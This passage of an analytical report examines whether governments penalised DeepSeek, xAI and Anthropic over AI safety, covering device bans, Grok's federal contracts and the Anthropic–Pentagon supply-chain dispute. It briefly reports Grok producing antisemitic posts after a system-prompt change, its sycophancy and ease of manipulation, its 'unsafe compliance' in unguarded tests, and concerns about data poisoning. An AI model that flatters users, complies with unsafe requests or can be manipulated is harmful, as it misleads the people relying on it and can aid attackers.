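Some of the security concerns about DeepSeek also apply to other chatbots. On 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. Berlin's data protection commissioner accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring data to China, but Christakis and Raj argue that EU rules on transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. Even if they are right, DeepSeek would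 still have to meet other EU duties, including those on security and transparency.

The data-flow argument does not depend on what the model will answer, because DeepSeek would have sent the same data to the same servers even if it had refused every dangerous request.

### What Congress and Homeland Security did

In February 2025, Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would have removed DeepSeek from all federal agencies. It had not passed a year later. Congress instead put narrower bans into the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025.

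*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as copied in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives the secretary of defense 30 days to remove from the Pentagon any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer. Contractors may not use that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and essential missions.

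Section 1532 of the NDAA bans only DeepSeek and High-Flyer outright. It directs the secretary to *consider* excluding AI from other companies if he decides that it threatens national security. A company is eligible for exclusion if it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is under the control of one of those countries, or appears on certain US government lists. The criteria do not include whether a model will help with weapons. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the section more broadly, as prohibiting AI from the four countries generally.

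For the intelligence agencies, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires standards for removing the DeepSeek application, or any later application or service, from national security systems.

Neither section gives a reason for naming DeepSeek. The law firm WilmerHale attributes the Pentagon ban to growing anxiety about Chinese-owned AI. Freshfields, another law firm, describes it as part of a series of defence acts that removed foreign technology from military supply chains, most notably the 2019 act's ban on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. These are lawyers' interpretations, but they fit the criteria Congress wrote into the law.

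Civilian agencies mostly made their own decisions about DeepSeek until July 2026, when Mullin signed an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department made the order public on 19 October. It requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, along with other companies' tools built on its models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the department's reasons as Chinese servers, the collection of personal data, the risk that prompts would reach China and the possibility that the models contain malware. A contractor that finds DeepSeek in its work for a civilian agency has three business days to report it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

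The contractor rules could cost DeepSeek more than the early device bans did. DeepSeek loses little revenue when civil servants stop using a free chatbot, but software companies with federal customers now have a reason not to build on DeepSeek at all. Some businesses had already followed their governments. In Australia, the telecoms companies Telstra, Optus and TPG restricted DeepSeek at work soon after the federal ban, and Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did so in Japan, citing data security. Christakis and Raj think regulatory pressure helped keep DeepSeek's share of Western markets low. But DeepSeek could not have avoided these losses by training its models to refuse more requests.

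### Who and what the bans left out

The scope of a ban also suggests its motive. An official who fears that data will reach China needs to block DeepSeek's own app and website, but could still let staff run a downloaded copy of the model on a government server, which need not send anything to DeepSeek. An official who distrusts anything a Chinese company has built would ban the downloaded copy as well. A ban meant to prevent catastrophic misuse would have to cover private users and the downloadable weights, and there would be no reason to exempt an American model that was just as easy to jailbreak.

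The Australian state of Victoria acted as if data was its main worry. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* bans DeepSeek's products from official devices but exempts open-source language models that run locally, if the code is open to inspection and agencies take suitable precautions. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, likewise said that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks. Running a local copy keeps data from going to China, but the copy is no better at refusing dangerous requests. A government worried about misuse would have treated local copies as the greater danger, because whoever runs one can alter it to refuse even fewer requests.

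US federal bodies were less willing to allow local copies. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following Energy Department requirements, announced a ban on DeepSeek's downloadable models on devices the department owns. Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, and the 2026 order covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's AI. Distrust of Chinese software explains bans this broad better than the data-flow argument alone, since a hidden flaw in a model could harm an agency even if the model never contacts a Chinese server.

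Even the broad American bans cover only the government's own work. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the 2026 order does not apply to private computers or personal use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called using DeepSeek a "personal choice" for members of the public, although it warned them that their data would go to China.

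Governments also did not usually extend these bans to Western models with similar weaknesses. Western Australia's direction expressly does not apply to other AI products (WA Government, 2025). Its agencies could still consider Meta's Llama, which had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, under the state's ordinary AI policy.

Italy and South Korea protected the public only from misuse of their data. The full Italian order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), lists breaches of EU rules on transparency, lawful processing, security and cooperation with the regulator, as well as DeepSeek's lack of a representative in the EU. It contains nothing about harmful answers.

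South Korea's case is more revealing because it shows what DeepSeek changed before its app returned to stores. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores in February 2025 at the regulator's request. Over the next ten weeks, it published a privacy policy in Korean, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, added age checks and appointed a local representative. The regulator also told it to delete data it had wrongly sent abroad and to improve its security. DeepSeek accepted these terms and reopened downloads on 28 April. Fixing its privacy practices was enough, as the reported conditions did not include making the model refuse more harmful requests.

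### Does "national security" include misuse?

The Florida directive comes closest to penalizing weak misuse safeguards. Patronis wrote that DeepSeek had "failed to block a single harmful prompt" in Cisco's test and was therefore open to cybercrime and other illegal activities. He mentioned a data breach at DeepSeek in the same sentence, and he based his conclusion on the company's "privacy vulnerabilities". The test result may have strengthened his view that DeepSeek was careless. But the rest of the directive deals mainly with data and China, and those concerns would probably have been enough for a ban without the test result.

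The Homeland Security order might be another exception. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department also warned of "inaccurate, biased, or harmful content". IBTimes UK, CyberScoop and Legal 500 do not mention it, so it was probably a minor point. The word "harmful", listed with "inaccurate" and "biased", could also mean answers that would embarrass or mislead an agency.

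The technical evidence that IBTimes UK describes comes from outside research into security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. If the department was concerned about misuse, it had better evidence available, because CAISI had published its jailbreak results for DeepSeek almost ten months before Mullin signed the order.

Defenders of the bans could reply that "national security" is a broad term that plainly covers a chemical attack. Governments may also have classified reasons. Limits on their legal powers also make the scope of the bans harder to interpret as evidence of motive. The 2018 act under which Mullin issued his order deals with federal purchasing and computer systems, so he could not simply have used it to ban DeepSeek from private homes. Officials who feared misuse might have banned it from official devices because that was the only quick step available.

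That reply weakens the scope test somewhat, but it doesn't explain the choices of people who had more freedom. Members of Congress can propose laws for the whole country, but Gottheimer and LaHood wrote a bill about government devices. Victoria could have banned local copies of the model but exempted them. Officials who explained what they meant by security also tended to describe spying. Foster's later direction on banned technology, issued in October 2025, refers to "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework*.

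A device ban would also do very little to prevent misuse. Civil servants are unlikely to use DeepSeek at work to build chemical weapons, and anyone who wants its help with that can download the model at home. Some officials may have privately worried about misuse, but the bans gave DeepSeek no reason to improve its safeguards, because none of them listed better safeguards as grounds for lifting the ban.

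Rivalry between the United States and China may also have motivated the bans. In September 2026, US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded to the Homeland Security order by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", as Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks* reported. China clearly has an interest in describing the order that way, and US officials could both want to hold back a rival and genuinely fear spying.

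In the most recent American proposal, from November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged Congress and federal agencies to ban all Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they cited national security, cybersecurity and dependence on Chinese technology. Such a rule would make nationality even more important, because a Chinese developer would lose its federal customers however well it protected its models against misuse.

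## Did Grok's failures cost xAI its US government business?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a better test of American buyers than DeepSeek because nobody could reject it for being Chinese. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public. Within eight months xAI had signed four agreements with the US government, the last of them for the military's classified systems. Its reported losses were small. A deal with GSA came some weeks later than its competitors' deals, and Grok stayed off a platform where federal employees try out AI models. Offensive posts and a quarrel between Musk and President Trump explain the late deal better than any worry about terrorists using Grok.

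### The posts and the contracts

Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. After an update in early July 2025, it praised Hitler and expressed antisemitic views, and xAI took it offline for a time, PolitiFact reported. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". The posts followed a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. The new instructions apparently told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. xAI apologised and blamed a code update.

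On 14 July, about a week after the posts, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) listed awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The same day, xAI announced that any federal agency could buy its products through GSA, according to FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government*.

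The Pentagon may have settled the contract before Grok's posts appeared, so the date alone doesn't prove that officials disregarded them. But xAI seems to have joined the process late. A former Pentagon contracting official said its contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), a press release from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

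Two people told Wired they believed GSA had dropped a deal with xAI because of Grok's antisemitic posts. GSA had met xAI's representatives on 4 June, and an xAI service agreement was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. By mid-August, GSA had announced similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic and launched USAi, its platform for trying out AI models, but had not included xAI in any of these. xAI's federal contract had also disappeared from the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to agencies. GSA replied that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

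Grok's removal from the list of products agencies can buy was temporary. In an email that Wired published later in August, GSA purchasing head Josh Gruenbaum told staff that Grok had to go back on the list, "ASAP per the WH" (White House). Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on sale again by the end of that week, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. On 25 September, GSA announced a full agreement that gave each agency Grok 4 and a faster version for $0.42 until March 2027, with support from xAI engineers.

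xAI's military business grew too. On 22 December 2025 it announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, with a first deployment planned for early 2026, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's AI Startup xAI Strikes Deal With Pentagon* (2025). In February a defence official confirmed an agreement to use Grok in classified systems, where Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available, as reported in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

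By June 2026 the government was defending xAI in court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres, and the Justice Department argued that cutting off the power would threaten national security. To support that argument, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that the military was already using Grok in Project Maven, its AI-assisted targeting programme. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by SpaceWar, describes his statement.

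*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined the portal, GenAI.mil, on 31 August 2026. By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI, and the Pentagon's version of Grok was called Starshield AI. In late September Musk shared a post on X claiming that Grok also helps power America.gov, a new federal website. An article from 24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Grok is now powering America.gov*, repeats the claim but gives no source beyond the post.

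### How much xAI lost

xAI had announced its GSA listing on 14 July and had it back by the end of August, so Grok was missing from the list for less than seven weeks. The discount deal came less than two months after those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Very little money was at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for $1, and xAI offered Grok for $0.42, so a thousand agencies would have paid xAI $420 in total. heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* judged that xAI had probably missed no major business, given these special prices. The delay could still have hurt xAI if agencies got used to ChatGPT or Claude in those weeks and never tried Grok, but xAI's offer lasted 18 months, which gave them plenty of time to try it.

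It is also unclear whether GSA was punishing xAI for Grok's posts or for Musk's quarrel with Trump. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Musk attacked Trump's spending bill and Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts. Engadget notes that GSA's approval seemed to stall after both the quarrel and the posts. The posts are the better-supported explanation, because the two people who spoke to Wired blamed them and knew about the discussions. But those two people were giving their belief about a decision that GSA never explained publicly.

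Grok's exclusion from USAi lasted longer, at least from August 2025 to late February 2026. People familiar with the matter attributed it largely to safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Early in 2026 GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the platform, and the logo went up, but users could still choose only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. This is the longest reported penalty, and it probably reduced xAI's exposure to federal employees somewhat. But USAi is only for experimenting, and agencies could buy Grok elsewhere during those months, except for the few weeks in summer 2025.

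Grok joined GenAI.mil about half a year after the planned date, but this delay doesn't appear to be another penalty, because it also affected ChatGPT, a competitor that had caused no comparable scandal. Pentagon officials had said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join the platform, and it arrived on the same day as Grok.

xAI's gains are hard to measure because $200 million is the most the Pentagon may spend on its contract, and xAI isn't guaranteed the whole amount. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting, under contracts worth "up to" $200 million each. When the Pentagon signed OpenAI's matching contract in June 2025, it committed $1,999,998, about 1%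 of the maximum.

Federal AI contracts commonly commit far less money than their potential value. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts $7.2 billion in committed funds against $91.8 billion in potential awards, or about 8%. At that ratio, xAI's contract, which has a $200 million ceiling, would have about $16 million in committed funds. This figure is only an illustration because one contract can differ greatly from the average, and it excludes whatever the Pentagon pays for Grok on its classified systems.

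Because Grok costs only $0.42, agencies have also hardly had to decide whether it is worth buying. They may have to when the offer ends in March 2027. Anthropic's $1 offer was due to expire in October 2026, and GSA negotiated a new agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. If xAI's deal changes in the same way, agencies that dislike Grok's safeguards will be able to withhold significant revenue from xAI by not using it.

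### What the warnings were about

Government officials had warned their superiors about Grok, but much of the public evidence comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. The officials' complaints also concern very different failures, and many critics group them all under "safety".

| Complaint | Kind of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts | Offensive output | Public posts |
| Too eager to please users, easy to manipulate | Reliability and security | Unnamed officials |
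| Prone to data poisoning | Security of the buyer's systems | Unnamed reviewers |
| "Particular security concerns" in an NSA review | Unspecified | Unnamed people, classified review |
| Private chats turning up on Google | Privacy | Press reports |
| Sexual images, including images of children | Misuse short of mass harm | Public images, researchers' estimates |
| "Unsafe compliance" | Misuse safeguards | Internal GSA report |
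| Weak guardrails, too little testing by xAI | Misuse safeguards | Unnamed people |
| Advice on murders and terrorist attacks | Help with attacks | Press report |

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by slipping false or biased material into the data behind it. An enemy could use it to make a military chatbot give wrong answers, so the Pentagon has good reason to worry, but it mainly endangers the customer. Grok's sycophancy is also mostly the customer's problem when it leads the chatbot to confirm a bad plan. Wilkins, drawing on the Journal's report, writes in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that concerns about manipulation reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA.

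The GSA team's report deals more directly with misuse. The team found that Grok's failures were not confined to unusual cases and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning a tendency to carry out unsafe requests. "Unguarded" may refer to how GSA tests models. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, told FedScoop in August 2025 that his team tested models with no system prompt, then with a normal one, then with one designed to bring out bad behaviour. If the report used the same method, Grok often complied with unsafe requests when it had no instructions to be careful.

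Federal agencies don't have to give their staff Grok in an unguarded setting. They can add their own instructions and filters, and their users are identifiable employees with supervisors. For that use, one could fairly read GSA's finding as a reason to set Grok up carefully, and an agency could buy it without being reckless. But a tendency to comply in unguarded settings matters much more when strangers can rent the model and choose the settings themselves.

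The National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024. It found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in others, including Claude, and the finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, people familiar with the review told the Journal. If they are right, the concerns hurt xAI's government business, though by an unknown amount. Nobody has said publicly what the concerns were, and they could have been about leaks or hacking as easily as about Grok helping attackers.

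The strongest evidence that a buyer penalized weak misuse safeguards comes from before January 2025. The Journal's unnamed sources said the CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok under President Biden, and that weak guardrails were one of several reasons. According to them, the office also found it hard to trace Grok's training data and thought the model fell short of federal standards for responsible AI. They also said xAI had put too little effort into red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Less than six months after Biden left office, the CDAO awarded xAI its contract, worth up to $200 million.

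Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026. His team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems, and people familiar with the matter said he resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to adopt AI. Johnson did not confirm this, but pointed the Journal to a farewell post that praised his staff and mentioned "impossible situations". Even by the unnamed sources' account, his complaint was about the department's whole approach, and Grok was one example.

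### How the government and xAI replied

Officials said little about the specific complaints. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA took AI safety seriously, had followed its established procedures with xAI and would keep Grok available to agencies. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called xAI one of the country's "national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. After the July 2025 award, GSA had told Fortune that it welcomed all American companies that accepted its terms.

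xAI did apologise for the antisemitic posts. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexual images of real people, Musk announced that xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers. But the company did not respond to the Journal's questions about the internal warnings, and it gave The Intercept no comment on its contracts.

Outside critics also failed to stop the government from using Grok. The campaign group Public Citizen repeatedly asked the White House budget office, which sets rules for agencies' use of AI, to block it. The group's October 2025 letter cited testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Public Citizen, 2025). By the group's account, he acknowledged that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the administration's own order against "woke AI". More than 30 organisations signed a third letter in February 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Federal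 Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. The Pentagon approved Grok for classified use that month.

Warren wrote to the Pentagon twice. In September 2025, she asked mainly whether Musk had used his time in government to win the contract, how the Pentagon would use Grok and who would be accountable for its failures. In March 2026, she asked for the classified agreement and the department's response to the GSA and NSA findings, and asked how it would prevent leaks, data poisoning and targeting mistakes (Warren, 2026).

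Both letters quoted a journalist's finding that Grok would give advice on murders and terrorist attacks, but none of the ten numbered questions in the second letter was specifically about whether Grok would help someone plan an attack. Warren was writing about military systems, whose users are unlikely to be planning terrorism. The Pentagon could have made its contract depend on how xAI protected the public version of Grok, but even Warren, one of xAI's most persistent critics in Congress, did not ask for that.

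### What buyers knew about help with attacks

Vox had published the warning about terrorist attacks in February 2025, more than four months before the first Pentagon award, according to Warren's second letter. The CDAO's announcement of the July contracts mentions the risks of advanced AI in general terms but no tests of any of the four companies' models. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four contracts, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Her criticism applied equally to Anthropic's award and xAI's.

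GSA had more evidence of Grok's failures by September. Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use* reports that a leak on 21 August 2025 exposed more than 370,000 Grok conversations to search engines, some of which contained instructions for assassination. Particle.news summarises other outlets, so the details need some caution. Grok was back on GSA's list about a week after the leak.

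GSA had also tested Grok by then, but the tests it described publicly mostly covered other dangers. Whitman's team measured how well models withstood attacks and whether they produced hate speech, and a guide connected with the project mentions toxicity and misinformation. GSA's statement in August 2025 said its evaluations "prioritize data security and accuracy". Another summary, Particle.news' *GSA clears xAI's Grok 4 for federal use in 42-cent OneGov deal*, says these tests found Grok 4 suitable under GSA's guidelines. Even if that is right, Grok could have passed without anyone checking what it would tell someone who wanted to spread a disease.

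The contract documents don't fill this gap. OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026 has a "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of it. Biddle found no such section in the papers released for xAI or Google. Many pages are heavily redacted, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements, so xAI may have accepted unpublished oversight terms. When Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon said Grok had met Impact Level 5, a security standard for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. The standard does not measure which requests a model refuses.

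Buyers had several warnings that Grok would help with violence, but no public measurement of how it compared with Claude or ChatGPT on biological, chemical or large cyberattacks. The leaked chats can't provide that comparison, because users of other chatbots may have received similar answers that never leaked. The government could have demanded one before signing. Perhaps it made one in secret, but none of its public explanations for choosing Grok mentions it.

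### Why the government kept buying

Price explains very little. GSA called the $0.42 Grok offer its cheapest AI deal so far, but the difference between $0.42 and $1 is too small to matter to a federal agency, and an agency could accept all the offers at once. The nominal prices mostly removed cost as a reason to decline.

The government's wish for several suppliers explains more. The Pentagon gave four companies the same contract ceiling in July 2025. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gives the same reason for adding Grok. GSA described Grok as the final leading model to join its collection. A buyer that wants every major American model would find it awkward to punish a developer by excluding its model. But this does not explain why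 GSA first dropped Grok and then hurried to restore it.

That reversal looks political. Gruenbaum wrote in his email that the instruction came from the White House, and he mentioned no new test result. Musk had led the administration's cost-cutting effort until a few days before the quarrel, and Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff, had gone to work for xAI. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, read the September deal as a sign that Musk and Trump were making up. Political ties probably helped xAI recover its place at GSA, but they can't account for every agreement, because the Pentagon signed its first contract with xAI in July, while the two men were still at odds.

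By early 2026 the Pentagon also had an urgent reason to want Grok. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon was threatening to drop it. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026). Grok was not an obvious replacement on quality. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a Washington think tank, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance right now". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and xAI's acceptance of the standard therefore explain the classified agreement better than Grok's abilities do.

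Some military users may prefer a model that refuses less. The Journal's sources said US officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. The sources did not say that weak safeguards were the reason, but a model that often declines to discuss attacks would imitate an enemy poorly. Two of the documents Biddle obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals of military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision.

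The people who tested Grok or reviewed its risks often wanted to keep it out of government, but their superiors made the decisions to buy it. GSA's testers kept Grok off USAi for at least six months but could not keep it off the list of products that agencies can buy. Johnson's team could write memos about Grok but not stop the Pentagon from signing. xAI therefore had little commercial reason to satisfy the officials who best understood Grok's weaknesses.

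## Who rewarded and who punished Anthropic for refusing military uses?

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for classified work, which xAI accepted. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude rose to first place on Apple's US App Store, and some people deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's own Pentagon deal.

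The dispute tests whether buyers act on a supplier's principles at all, though neither reaction was about how well Claude resists criminals or terrorists. A later ruling by the appeals court in Washington could make it riskier to sell the military a model trained to refuse requests.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a separate version, Claude Gov, with its own usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided the first of Anthropic's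 two lawsuits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use" terms, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such wording. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough yet, given how grave a mistake could be.

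The Pentagon also had a serious argument. An army cannot easily depend on a tool whose maker can rule out lawful operations. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who reserves this kind of control creates "operational uncertainty". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

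The two prohibitions were limits on a known customer rather than misuse safeguards, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Claude Gov's monitor could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. Anthropic also couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or switch the model off. It relied on the Pentagon to keep a promise, which would not work with a terrorist. Dropping the prohibitions would not have made it easier for strangers to get help with a biological weapon from the public version of Claude.

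### The order and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about its models being unsafe. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered the military and the second that the military needed it.

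Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority to impose that wider boycott.

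Federal agencies quickly stopped using Claude. GSA suspended it on its USAi platform, the federal personnel office blocked access, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

The formal paperwork came in March and relied on two laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Each law required a separate lawsuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
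| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might interfere with the product | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction blocks the designation | Designation stands, Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

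In July 2026, Homeland Security used the same 2018 act to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The government therefore applied the law both to DeepSeek, whose models answered nearly every harmful request in tests, and to Anthropic, one of the developers whose models answered far fewer. The models' willingness to answer harmful requests played little or no part in either decision.

The designation worried some of Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses asked the company about it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. The company made this forecast to persuade a judge, but the government offered nothing to rebut it.

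Anthropic had not yet suffered most of the threatened loss by the summer, largely because the California court suspended the measures on 26 March. The government argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts were still in place.

Officials also still wanted Anthropic's products. On 4 March, two days after Michael had described the company in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. GSA's new pay-per-use agreement with Anthropic followed. Although the Pentagon did penalize Anthropic, much of the rest of the government seems to have treated the matter as a dispute between the two.

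### Why the two courts disagreed

Rita Lin, the judge in California, started from the definition in the older law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at hidden tampering. A supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not tampering in secret, even if the customer finds the insistence infuriating.

By then the government had also abandoned much of its technical case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped pressing the point. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.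 Its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company, and it attributed that distrust partly to Anthropic's statements to the press.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She weighed the timing heavily against the Pentagon, because Michael wrote his four-page justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by ordinary means.

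In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that they relied on the broader wording of the 2018 act and did not reject Lin's reading of the statute in her case. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it.

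Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply bad intent, as the words around it do. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Katsas wrote that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

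The majority also disagreed with Lin about the facts. It found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because Anthropic spoke out. It excused the lack of advance notice as a matter of urgency because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm openly doubts several of these findings.

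Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the argument in May, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says her dissent concerned the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. It describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition, but that was the majority's view, so the summary is probably missing a "not". Trump nominated both judges in the majority, but another Republican president nominated Henderson, so party loyalty doesn't fully explain the split.

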